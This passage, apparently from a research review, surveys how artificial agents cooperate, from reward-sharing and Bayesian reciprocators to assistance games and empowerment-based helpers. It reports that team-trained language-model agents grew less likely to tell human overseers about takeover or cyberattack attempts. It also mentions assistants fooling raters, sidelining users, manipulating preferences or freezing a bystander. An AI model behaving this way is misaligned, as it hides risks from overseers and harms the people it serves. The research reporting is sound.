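Telling each agent what it had just done helped the simplest of the four methods tested this way do much better than chance. The agents also had a memory, so they could now connect the reward with having dropped the key earlier. The other three methods, all designed for training several agents together, still failed. Success with the simplest method varied a lot until Malenfant and Richards added a correction to the learning rule that accounts for changes in the agents' policies.

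The successful agents had lacked information about their own actions, rather than about their partner's reward. Adding a term for the partner's reward probably wouldn't have solved the problem. With w = 1, an agent would gain more when its partner's door opened, but the extra reward would arrive at the same time as the team reward, long after the agent had dropped the key. A forecast that rose as soon as the partner picked up the key might help, but the agent would have to be close enough to see the partner pick it up.

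### Teams of language models

According to *Maestro* (2025), which presents its own training method, most existing methods for training language models to work in groups reward the team as a whole. If three models discuss a maths problem and the final answer is right, training reinforces what all three wrote, including any parts that were useless.

Some newer methods try to assign credit more exactly. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) gives each model a training signal that reflects its marginal contribution to the joint reward. For example, if one model drafts a solution and a second corrects it, the first should get little credit if the second would have done just as well alone. The signal still measures what a model did for the team's score and doesn't depend on what its partner wanted.

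*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) rewards models for sharing information with the team, for requesting it, and for their private answers. A single model plays every member of the team. Early in training it seldom asks useful questions, so the researchers add a few demonstrations at points where asking would be the best move. A model trained this way may learn to tell others what they need to know because it was rewarded for sharing information.

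The developers of Kimi K2.5 avoided part of the problem by training only the model that directs the others. Zarov and colleagues instead trained all the members of their groups together. In each group, one agent acts as chief executive and hires specialists, and the agents coordinate through a message board and shared files.

During training, these agents reasoned more about one another and offered more help. The share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. On a set of difficult proofs, a chief executive with eight specialists scored 39.0%, while the same model working alone scored 23.8%. Much of the benefit came from doing more work, though. Across the benchmarks, a single agent allowed to write as much as the whole group recovered about four fifths of the advantage, but took about three times as long.

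The training rewarded only the group's score, and a colleague's success raised that score. An agent with no regard for its colleagues would therefore have had the same reason to help them, so the offers of help don't show that the agents had come to value their colleagues' success.

In tests that gave the agents a chance to seize control from humans, join a cyberattack or sign a doctored safety report, they almost always refused. But as training went on, they became less likely to tell a human overseer outside their group about the takeover or the cyberattack. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports, though their experiments don't isolate the cause. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that models will learn to care about people by learning to work as a team.

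A more direct test would pair an agent with a colleague whose task no longer counts towards the group's score, and make sure the agent knows this. If the agent still spent time helping, it would be doing so with no incentive from the team reward. It might only be following a habit from training, though, so the researchers would also need to vary whether the colleague wanted the help.

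## Agents that infer what a partner wants

Peysakhovich and Lerer's caring agents gave a partner's reward the same weight whatever the partner did, so a selfish partner could exploit them. People are usually more selective about whom they help. A man who has twice helped his neighbour move house, and got no help with his own move, may decline to help a third time. An artificial agent could be selective too if it inferred from its partners' behaviour what they wanted and used that to decide how much to care about them.

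### Caring about those who care back

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent like this and called it the Bayesian Reciprocator. With one partner, it maximizes

u = own payoff + b × partner's payoff

where b is its belief, between 0 and 1, that the partner follows this same rule. The belief takes the place of w. If the agent is certain that its partner is another reciprocator, it counts the partner's payoff as much as its own. If it is certain that its partner is something else, it ignores the partner's payoff.

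The agent repeats the same steps in every game.

1. It starts with a belief of 0.5 that a new partner is a reciprocator. It divides the other 0.5 equally among the other types of player in the simulation, such as selfish players, who have w = 0, and altruists, who have w = 1 towards everyone.
2. It chooses the action with the highest u, though it sometimes slips and does something else.
3. It watches what its partner does and works out how likely each type would have been to do that, given the payoffs on offer and what the partner believed at the time.
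4. It multiplies its belief in each type by that likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay 1 to give the other 3. Bob is a reciprocator, and to keep the sums short, he considers only two possibilities, that Alice is a reciprocator or that she is selfish. A reciprocator who thinks well of Bob does him the favour with probability 0.9. A selfish player does it only by mistake, with probability 0.1. If Alice does the favour, Bob's belief that she is a reciprocator becomes

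(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Bob counts the 3 that Alice would gain from a favour as 3b, so he does her one when b is above 1/3.

| What Bob has seen | His belief b | What Alice's gain is worth to him (3b) | Does he pay 1 to help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Alice did a favour | 0.9 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Alice refused | 0.1 | 0.3 | No |
| Alice did two favours, then refused | 0.9 | 2.7 | Yes |
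| Alice refused just after he had refused her | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes |

Bob stops helping a stranger who refuses him, but he keeps helping someone who refuses him after helping him twice. He also discounts a refusal from Alice if he refused her first. If his refusal made her think he was selfish, she would refuse him whether she was a reciprocator or selfish, so he can't tell from her refusal which she is.

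To make that allowance, Bob has to know what Alice believes about him. Her belief depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on without end. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid the regress by having players assume that everyone who saw the same events drew the same conclusions. Bob works out what any onlooker would conclude from the events he and Alice both saw, and assumes Alice concluded the same.

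The Bayesian Reciprocator represents its partner's reward, and values it only if the partner also seems to be a reciprocator. But it infers only part of what it represents. Bob knows from the rules of the game that a favour is worth 3 to Alice, much as Hughes's agents had one another's rewards from the programmer. He infers how much Alice cares about his payoff, which amounts to estimating her w. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that real players also differ in their tastes, but they leave this out, so Bob could not find out whether Alice preferred pears to apples.

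Bob considers only the current game, so he doesn't help Alice in the hope of getting help in return. He would still do her a favour in a round they both knew was the last, as long as b was above 1/3.

If Bob became sure that Alice was an altruist, his concern would also disappear (b would fall to 0), and he would accept her favours without returning them. He would be slow to reach that conclusion, because altruists and reciprocators both start by helping. When all three types are possible, one favour from Alice raises his belief that she is a reciprocator only from 0.5 to 0.64.

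### Survival in a simulated population

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues put the agent into simulated populations where successful types spread. Players earn payoffs by playing one another. Then a randomly chosen player copies the type of another player, usually one that did well. Occasionally, the chosen player switches to a random type instead.

Most well-known strategies for repeated games work only in one game. Tit for tat, for instance, requires knowing which action counts as cooperating. The researchers therefore wrote a program that generated a new game each time. One player chose between doing nothing and various actions that gave other players more than the player gave up, and none of the actions were labeled.

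In populations of ten players, with slips in 2.5% of actions, selfish players did best when each pair played fewer than three games together. With three or more games, reciprocators became the most common type. With nine games, reciprocators did better than selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of actions were slips. Reciprocators also outcompeted players that tried to keep their total payoffs equal to their partners'.

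In another set of simulations, no two players met more than once, but they could sometimes watch other players' games. Bob could then refuse to help a stranger because he had seen her treat others badly. Reciprocators came to dominate the population once enough of the games could be watched. They also recognized altruists sooner, because altruists helped players that everyone knew to be selfish.

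When every game was public, cooperation survived a slip rate of more than 20%. But selfish players won when observers misperceived 7.5% or more of the actions, because players then formed different beliefs while assuming that they agreed.

### Against strategies that track behaviour

The researchers also entered the agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it faced strategies that look only at the previous round. Besides tit for tat, they included:

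- a generous version of tit for tat, which overlooks about two thirds of defections
- win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move if its partner cooperated and changes it if its partner defected
- Forgiver, which defects once after a partner exploits it and then cooperates again

When the Bayesian Reciprocator was absent, the most successful cooperative strategy was win-stay, lose-shift if players moved at the same time, and Forgiver if they took turns. Both succeeded only when games were long, mistakes were rare, and the recipient of help gained much more than the helper lost. Otherwise, players that always defected took over.

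When the researchers added the Bayesian Reciprocator, it became the most common type under nearly all the conditions tested, with either order of play. Cooperation also spread to shorter games and less valuable favours. The simpler strategies failed when the slip rate rose above 10%, while the Bayesian Reciprocator still won at two to three times that rate.

Representing and valuing a partner's reward therefore helped a lot in difficult conditions, but in easy ones simpler strategies could cooperate without doing either. It is less clear how much of the advantage came from inferring what partners cared about, because the Bayesian Reciprocator used everything it had seen while its rivals remembered only one round. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues attribute its tolerance of slips to gathering evidence over many rounds. A strategy that just counted how often its partner had cooperated might tolerate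 slips nearly as well, but they don't report testing one.

The agent had other advantages. Its list of possible types matched the types in the population, so it never met a player whose type wasn't on the list. It also faced no penalty for its extra computation, while an animal's brain uses energy that the animal has to get from food.

Its initial optimism also suited the payoffs in the games it played. In the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with b = 0.5 would defect if it expected its partner to cooperate, because cooperating is then the better choice only when b is above 2/3. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found that their results held for a range of starting beliefs, but in their games an agent needed less concern for its partner to cooperate.

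### Putting oneself in the partner's place

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built the inference into their agent. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues had earlier built in a different kind of inference, in which the agent used its own policy to work out a partner's goal. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they trained a neural network to choose actions based on the state of the game, the agent's own goal and its current guess at the other player's goal.

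Much as in goal mirroring, the agent improves its guess about the other player's goal by running its own network from that player's position and moving the guess towards the goal that best explains the player's last move. It usually does this ten times after each move. Mohamed's and Raileanu's agents both use themselves as a model for their partners. Mohamed's agents assumed that a partner liked what they liked, whereas Raileanu's assume only that a partner with a given goal would act as they would with that goal, so they can discover that it wants something else.

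In one test, two agents moved around a grid containing four coins of each of three colours. Each agent had a target colour that the other couldn't see. Both received the same reward, calculated from the coins they collected together: the square of the number in each target colour, added up, minus the square of the number in the third colour. Collecting four coins in each target colour and none in the third would earn them 32, while four in one target colour, three in the other and one in the third would earn 24. A good player therefore collects coins in its partner's colour as well as its own.

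The agents that inferred goals collected clearly more coins in their partner's colour than in the useless colour. Agents that didn't infer goals collected about equal numbers of the two. Some of those agents had learned a partner model that predicted the other player's next action correctly about half the time, but they still couldn't tell which coins it wanted.

Inferring goals also helped agents compete. In another game, each agent had to collect ingredients for a recipe, but there were only enough for one to finish. The agents that inferred goals won about 75% to 80% of games against agents that didn't. They gained nothing from their opponent's success, so they represented its goal without valuing it.

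In a third game, an agent could reach its goal only if its partner stood on the switch that opened the right door. The advantage was smaller in this game. An agent could recognize what a partner was doing only after learning to play both roles, and it took longer to work out the goal. Across the three games, the agents inferred the right goal in roughly 60% to 80% of episodes.

### Partner models that nobody built in

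Mon-Williams's cooking agents had no built-in method of inference, but their memory came to hold information about how fast a partner worked. To test whether the agents could update this information, Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production dropped, then recovered as the agent gave the new partner the job it was better at. On a two-dimensional map, the agent's memory states moved from the area typical of partners like the old one to the area typical of partners like the new one.

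Even agents that couldn't see their partners adapted to them. These agents could observe only what was on their own square and what they were carrying. Their partners ranged from reliable to erratic. Agents trained with varied partners made an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents with no memory.

Training with many partners wasn't enough to produce a detailed partner model. Agents that met many partners but couldn't assign them jobs had less use for information about them, and held even less of it than agents trained with only one partner.

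By the same logic, an agent should learn to estimate what its partners want if they want different things and it can act on the difference. Raileanu's coin game meets both conditions, but the agents without built-in inference didn't learn to do this, even though they also had a memory. They may have had too little time, since each agent made only ten moves per game, while a cooking episode lasted at least 400 steps. Raileanu and colleagues also judged these agents by the coins they collected and didn't probe their memories, so the agents may have held some information about their partner's colour without using it.

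The cooking experiment can't show whether cooperation requires representing a partner's reward. The agent and its partners all worked for the same reward, so partners did not differ in what they wanted, and the agent had no such differences to discover.

### Selfish players that learn to read each other

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained selfish agents to play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent chose its moves with a sequence model, a network that reads the whole game so far. Such a network can adapt to an opponent during a game without changing its weights, an ability called in-context learning.

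The agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents. Each simple opponent had a fixed, randomly chosen probability of cooperating in the first round, and another for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. An agent wasn't told which opponent it faced, so it had to work this out from the moves.

The learning agents came to cooperate, even though each maximized only its own reward. They defected if they trained only against another learner, or if the researchers told them at the start who their opponent was. Knowing more about their opponents therefore made them less cooperative, the opposite of what we would expect if accurate knowledge of a partner were enough for cooperation.

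Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion. An extortionist arranges its responses so that its opponent does best by cooperating, while the extortionist takes the larger share. Kleiman-Weiner's tournament included such a strategy, which shows how it works. It defects in the first round and then cooperates with these probabilities:

| Extortionist's last move | Opponent's last move | Chance that the extortionist cooperates |
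|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperated | 85% |
| Cooperated | Defected | 50% |
| Defected | Cooperated | 35% |
| Defected | Defected | 0% |

Suppose cooperating means giving up 1 unit of reward so that the other player gains 3. An opponent that always defects against the extortionist gets nothing. If the opponent always cooperates, the extortionist ends up cooperating 70% of the time, so the opponent earns 0.7 × 3 − 1 = 1.1 a round and the extortionist earns 3 − 0.7 = 2.3. An opponent that adapts to maximize its own reward will accept this unfair division because always defecting would earn it less.

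The researchers tested the explanation in stages. They first trained an agent against only the simple opponents, and it learned to find a good reply to each during the game. They then stopped training that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the first by exploiting its readiness to adapt. When the researchers paired two extorting agents and let both keep learning, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating.

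An agent told who its opponent is doesn't need to adapt during the game, so the opponent can't use that adaptation to put pressure on it. Having to infer who the opponent is helps because it makes each agent responsive to the other. The agents do model their partner, since they estimate how it will respond, but their training didn't reward them for what it earned.

These agents should also exploit a partner that cooperates whatever they do, because defecting is the best reply to it. The Bayesian Reciprocator would do the same to a known altruist, despite its concern for other reciprocators. The two kinds of agent should behave differently in a round that both players know is the last. Weis and colleagues ended their games after 100 rounds, but they say this was long enough for their small networks to play as if there were no end.

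The Bayesian Reciprocator and Weis's agents both infer what kind of partner they have. Neither addresses how partners who are willing to cooperate settle on the same goal.

### One imagined "We"

Tao Gao's research group at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied this problem with a hunting game. Three hunters chase one, two or four faster prey, so they do best when they all chase the same one. In *Imagined We* (Zhao, 2023), a master's thesis from the group, reward-sharing hunters divided every catch equally and had no penalty for moving, so they had no reason to free-ride. They still did worse as the number of prey increased, although more prey meant more chances to catch something. Each hunter tended to chase the nearest prey.

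Gao's group proposed that people avoid this by each imagining a single agent, "We", that controls all the hunters as if they were parts of its body. In the version for artificial hunters, each hunter repeats three steps.

1. It picks a prey as We's target, choosing more often the ones it currently thinks likely.
2. It works out how We would move all three hunters to catch that prey, then makes its own part of the move and expects the others to make theirs.
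3. It observes how all three actually moved and updates its belief about which prey We are after.

Suppose three hunters are chasing two prey, A and B, and each hunter initially thinks either prey is equally likely to be the shared target. If the target is A, each hunter moves towards A with probability 0.8. If the target is B, each still moves towards A with probability 0.4, because the prey are close together. Two hunters move towards A and one doesn't. The likelihood of this is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if A is the target and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 if B is, so the probability each hunter assigns to A rises from 0.5 to 0.57. The third hunter sees the same moves and is now slightly more likely to pick A. If all three move towards A at the next step, the probability rises to 0.91. A small initial majority can therefore lead the hunters to agree on a target without sending messages.

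The number of prey did not significantly affect how well the Imagined We hunters did. They stayed in contact with a prey longer than reward-sharing hunters did, though not as long as people did. The thesis's entropy results are harder to interpret. Zhao used entropy to measure how widely the hunters spread their touches among the prey, with lower values meaning more shared focus. But people and the Imagined We hunters reportedly had higher entropy than the reward-sharing hunters, which by that definition would make them less focused.

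In the group's later study, *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an “Imagined We”* (2025), people and Imagined We hunters again kept up their performance as the number of prey grew, but reward-sharing hunters did not. Human observers rated every member of the human and Imagined We teams as contributing a lot to a catch, even those far from the prey.

Mixed teams of people and Imagined We hunters did about as well as all-human teams, but replacing more of the people with reward-sharing hunters made both the hunting and the experience of teamwork worse. The lab's demonstrations for *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting* suggest why. In one, a reward-sharing hunter kept chasing a different prey from its two human teammates. One of the people then gave up on the prey the two had been chasing together, and all three ended up chasing different prey.

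An Imagined We hunter represents the joint goal, not what its partners gain. Suppose a catch is worth 10 to one hunter, 1 to another and nothing to a third, who came only because his friends asked him. If all three run towards prey A, they conclude that "We want prey A", just as they would if the catch were worth 10 to everybody. The hunters use reward to learn how to corner a prey once they have chosen it, but during the hunt they track the target and don't need a separate estimate of what the catch is worth to each partner. If all the prey were worth the same, knowing each partner's payoff would not help them choose between them.

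This comes closer to Tomasello's idea of a joint goal than u does, since the hunters act as a group with a single aim. But it leaves out much of what he means by commitment, because the hunters don't owe one another anything and can leave without asking. They stick to a target because their beliefs have converged on it, and they choose again at every step.

The Imagined We model also assumes that everyone is cooperating. Zhao criticizes training with a shared reward for making the same assumption before learning begins. The model's hunters infer which prey the group is pursuing, but not whether the others are cooperating. If one of them stood still to save effort, the others would treat its behaviour as evidence about the target. The Bayesian Reciprocator could conclude that such a partner was selfish, but in the games its designers generated, only one player acted at a time, so partners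 never had to agree on a target.

The hunting results don't show that cooperation in general requires a joint goal. Downes and colleagues chose group hunting as their main example for assessing theories of joint agency partly because many other animals hunt together. Tsutsui's team trained predators that coordinated without any built-in representation of a "We", but those predators had only one prey to chase. The imagined agent helped most when the hunters had to choose among several prey.

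## Machines that help people, with and without learning what they want

In Raileanu's coin game, an agent only had to work out which of three colours its partner wanted. People want too many things for a programmer to list, and a machine that helps them usually has no use for the result. Some researchers have built machines that learn what a person wants and try to provide it, while others have built machines that try to give her more options without estimating which one she wants.

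### A robot that doesn't want coffee

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described a model that researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment, and both receive the person's reward. The person knows her reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches what she does.

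In an assistance game, the robot always aims to get the person what she wants, and only its estimate of what she wants changes. If she makes coffee every morning, she evidently wants coffee, and a robot that copied her reward function would want coffee too. The robot in an assistance game would instead try to get coffee for her. In the formula for u, its own reward is zero and w is 1. The designer makes the robot value her reward, but the robot has to learn to represent it.

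Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.7 to a guest wanting tea and 0.3 to her wanting coffee. The right drink gives her a reward of 10, the wrong one gives −10, and answering a question reduces her reward by 1.

- Making tea at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.
- Asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9.

The robot therefore asks, although nobody rewarded it for asking. If its best guess has probability p of being right, acting at once is worth 20p − 10, so it should ask whenever p is below 0.95. A robot with the same goal that was certain what the person wanted would never ask.

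The person also has a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that saw this might conclude that she much prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. By making one of each, she loses 0.04 but can show the robot that she values the two about equally. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

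*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games, one that also works without assuming the person is rational. In its solutions to larger games, the person taught the robot, which interpreted her actions as teaching.

### Building somebody else's house

Early assistance games had about ten possible goals, but the one in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) has more than 10^400. A person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft. The space has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, counting air. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Both gain 1 point when either of them places or removes a block correctly, and both lose 1 when either makes a mistake.

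Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard reinforcement learning method, with a simulated person as the partner. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned that building loses points before it could learn what to build. Some changes to the method helped a little, and the best version built 7% of the house. One change was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

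Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the plan from deciding what to do. One neural network learns to produce four things:

- a probability for each type of block at each position in the finished house
- a prediction of the person's next action
- a forecast of future reward
- a choice of action for the assistant

Before each move in training, the assistant simulates various sequences of actions, using its predictions of the plan it can't see and of the person's future actions. It therefore learns a partner model and, separately, a representation of the partner's reward. With a simulated person that imitated human players, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the number of blocks the person placed or removed from 200 to 158.

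After training, the assistant did just as well when it chose each action directly from the network, without simulating anything. It may therefore not need to use its explicit prediction of the plan. But an assistant trained without a memory built almost nothing, which suggests that the assistant does need to keep track of what the person has been doing.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. The first learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the plan, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line. The second was a copy of the first, trained further to imitate an experienced player who had helped other people build. The table shows the results with a more realistic simulated person, who completed about 90% of the house alone.

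| Assistant | Share of house it built | Blocks the person placed or removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts a builder | 2.3% | 240 |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

The comparison somewhat favours AssistanceZero, because it could practise with the simulated person for as long as the researchers liked, while they had recorded the expert in only nine games. They also didn't test an assistant trained on people's ratings of its actions, which is how developers commonly train language models.

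Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with the assistant that imitated an expert, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. The order varied, and they didn't know which assistant they had. They rated the imitator's helpfulness 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human's 4.0. They also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how it responded to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks. AssistanceZero used the correction as evidence about the house the person wanted, whereas an assistant that only predicted the person's next move might have left them to remove the remaining blocks themselves.

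Laidlaw and colleagues argue that an assistant trained on ratings can gain reward by fooling the person who rates it, while one trained in an assistance game can't, because its reward depends on what the person actually wanted. But calculating that reward during training requires information about what the person wanted. In the Minecraft game, a program could check every block against the plan. For language models, the researchers suggest having another model judge whether the assistant has completed a written task, but that model could be wrong.

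### Counting a person's options

Suppose a woman in a corridor can enter any of four unlocked rooms. Her empowerment, a measure of how many different outcomes she can bring about, is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one room in four. If a robot unlocks another 12 rooms, she has 16 to choose from and her empowerment rises to 4 bits. A robot that maximizes her empowerment will unlock the doors without knowing which room she wants.

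Outcomes count toward a person's empowerment only if her actions determine them. If an elevator's buttons are broken and it stops at one of 16 floors at random, she could end up on any of them, but her empowerment is zero. Formally, empowerment is the mutual information between a person's actions and the states that follow, which measures how well the actions predict the states.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained helpers to maximize a closely related quantity they called choice. In its simplest form, choice is the number of states that another agent, the leader, can reach within a given number of steps. In one small grid, the leader wanted an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper received no reward for the apple, but when it was trained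 to look far enough ahead, it learned to stand on the switch because the leader could reach more places with the door open.

In a second game, two agents could collect an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. The leader collected about as many apples with a helper trained to maximize the leader's choice as with one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers trained to maximize the leader's choice protected it from pursuers better than helpers trained on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this is because the leader's choice changed at every step, while its reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught it.

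But these helpers had some indirect information about the leader's reward, though they never saw it. In the apple and tag games, the researchers measured the leader's choice by how evenly its policy spread probability over its possible next moves. That policy came from training the leader to collect apples or avoid capture, so its reward had shaped the measure used to train the helper. For example, a leader with several apples within reach has several good moves, while one stuck beside an apple waiting for a partner has only one.

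### From mazes to computer code

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the idea practical in larger environments, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Their assistant learns to predict which states a person will reach after each of her actions, and tries to make those predictions depend as much as possible on which action she takes.

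They measure "effective" empowerment, which is based on how the person actually behaves, while the traditional measure is based on the most control she could have. Effective empowerment is easier to estimate, but if the woman in the corridor always enters the same room, hers is zero there however many doors are open, because anyone could predict the outcome without knowing her action. An assistant might therefore assign little value to helping someone who knows exactly what she wants.

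Myers and colleagues proved that maximizing effective empowerment guarantees people a minimum average reward, under strong assumptions. People must tend to choose better actions over worse ones and be able to reach every state eventually, and the assistant must look far enough ahead. People's possible rewards must also be spread evenly over the states, so that no state is more likely to be valuable than another. The average is over all the goals a person might have, so the result doesn't guarantee that the assistant helps any particular person.

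*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part the assistant guessed wrong. Ellis and colleagues trained their assistant to write the predictable part and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

1. They take a program and cut it off at a random point.
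2. A language model estimates the probability of each word or symbol that comes next.
3. They find the longest continuation whose total probability is still above a threshold, and train the assistant to write that much and no more.

With the threshold used in the simulations, the words the assistant writes must have a combined probability above about 0.8. If the next three words each have a probability of 0.95 and the fourth has 0.5, the combined probability is about 0.86 for the first three and about 0.43 for all four. The assistant therefore learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

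In the simulations, a language model playing the programmer solved far more problems with this assistant than with assistants trained on the same programs without the stopping rule. Eighteen people then compared the assistant with an untrained version that could suggest up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words). The trained assistant used a lower threshold for this test, about 6%, which allows longer suggestions. Most participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained version's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it.

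These measures don't show whether people wrote better programs. The trained assistant's suggestions were also about half as long, so people may have preferred them because they were shorter. But in the simulations, the trained assistant did better than an untrained one limited to ten tokens.

The coding assistant doesn't estimate what the programmer wants, but it depends on a prediction of what she will type. That is a partner model, and it came from complete programs, which reflect what their writers were trying to do. (In this case, the "writer" was another language model.)

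### Misreading the person

An assistant that infers goals can infer the wrong one. Suppose two robots that value the guest's reward equally see her reach for the coffee jar by mistake, when she probably wants tea. One robot assumes people reach for the wrong thing only 1% of the time, so it raises its probability for coffee from 0.3 to 0.98 and makes coffee without asking. The other allows for a 20% chance of a slip, so it raises its probability from 0.3 to only 0.63 and asks her which she wants.

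Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar problem in the Minecraft game. They trained some of their simulated people only to finish the house, and these completed at least 96% of it in five minutes, while real players completed 42%. Assistants trained with these builders did worst when tested with the other simulated people. The best assistants had trained with partners that combined planning with imitation of real players.

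A robot also can't infer a goal that isn't on its list of possible goals. If it considers only tea and coffee, it will interpret everything a guest does as evidence for one or the other, even if she wants water. Because it doesn't drink, it can't guess from its own tastes the way Mohamed's agents did.

A machine that maximizes a person's empowerment doesn't estimate her goal, but it can still mispredict her behavior. For example, a coding assistant that wrongly predicts a programmer will write the usual next line will insert it, and she will have to delete it.

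### When she changes her mind

The standard assistance game assumes that the person's reward function stays the same. Suppose a robot has become 99% sure that its owner wants tea, and then she switches to coffee. The robot allows for a 20% chance that she reaches for the wrong drink by mistake. When she reaches for the coffee, its probability for tea falls only to 96%, so it makes tea without asking. When she reaches for the coffee a second time, the probability falls to 86% and the robot asks.

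The designer could tell the robot that her tastes may change. If it assumes a 10% chance each day that she has switched, it will ask every morning, because it is never more than 90% sure. Asking is useful if she changes her mind that often, but a nuisance if she has drunk tea for thirty years. The designer also has to decide whether the robot should serve what she wants now or what she will want later. A robot rewarded for satisfying whatever she wants at the time could gain by persuading her to want something easy to provide, such as tap water.

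A machine that maximizes a person's empowerment can adapt more easily if she changes her mind, because it keeps both tea and coffee within her reach. But it may have less reason to make either, since she can't turn a cup of tea into coffee.

### More than one person

The designer of a robot that assists several people has to decide how much weight to give each of them. Suppose turning up the heating is worth 6 to Ana and −4 to Ben. With equal weights, the robot turns it up. But the designer can't be sure that the 6 and the −4 are comparable without an agreed scale for people's rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention people with competing aims only as a possible extension of their model.

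A machine that serves one person also affects others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each had a goal square and got a new one whenever they reached it. One kind of assistant maximized the user's empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and helped with it. The table shows the share of layouts, out of 100 per row, in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

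| What the assistant could do | Maximized the user's empowerment | Inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The researchers counted any drop in empowerment, so an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander might lower its empowerment in about half the layouts by chance. This makes the first two rows hard to interpret, but the 96% is much clearer. The assistant that inferred the user's goal kept freezing the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, because it calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander would move at random.

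Neither assistant gave any weight to the bystander's reward or empowerment. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learned to leave the box there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where helping only the user had harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less, and the researchers had no principled way to weight the two people's empowerment. Measuring everyone's options in bits also ignores how much the options matter. An office worker who loses one of two fire exits loses 1 bit, and so does a colleague who can now choose from eight sandwiches instead of 16.

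### Options nobody wants

Empowerment can also lead a machine to protect a person's options at the expense of the person's goal. In another of Franzmeyer's grids, the apple was in a dead end, and the leader could get it without help. Some helpers that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because the leader had fewer places to go inside the dead end than out in the open. Helpers that looked further ahead and gave enough weight to the future stayed out of the way.

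Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose a robot can unlock either a wing with four rooms or a wing with 16, and a visitor wants to reach one particular room. If each of the 20 rooms is equally likely, unlocking the larger wing gives her an 80% chance of reaching it. But if she is carrying a library book and the library is in the smaller wing, the robot should unlock that one. A robot that only counts rooms will still unlock the larger wing, while one that infers goals will unlock the smaller wing once it thinks she is more likely than not to want a room there.

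People sometimes want fewer options. A smoker trying to quit may ask a friend to hide her cigarettes, but a friend who cared only about her empowerment would have a reason to refuse.

### Does helping require knowing what someone wants?

Franzmeyer's door experiment is good evidence that cooperation doesn't require representing a partner's reward. The helper opened the leader's way to the apple even though its own reward didn't count the apple's square more than any other. Some helpers also blocked the dead end, which shows that the helpers didn't value the leader's reward either.

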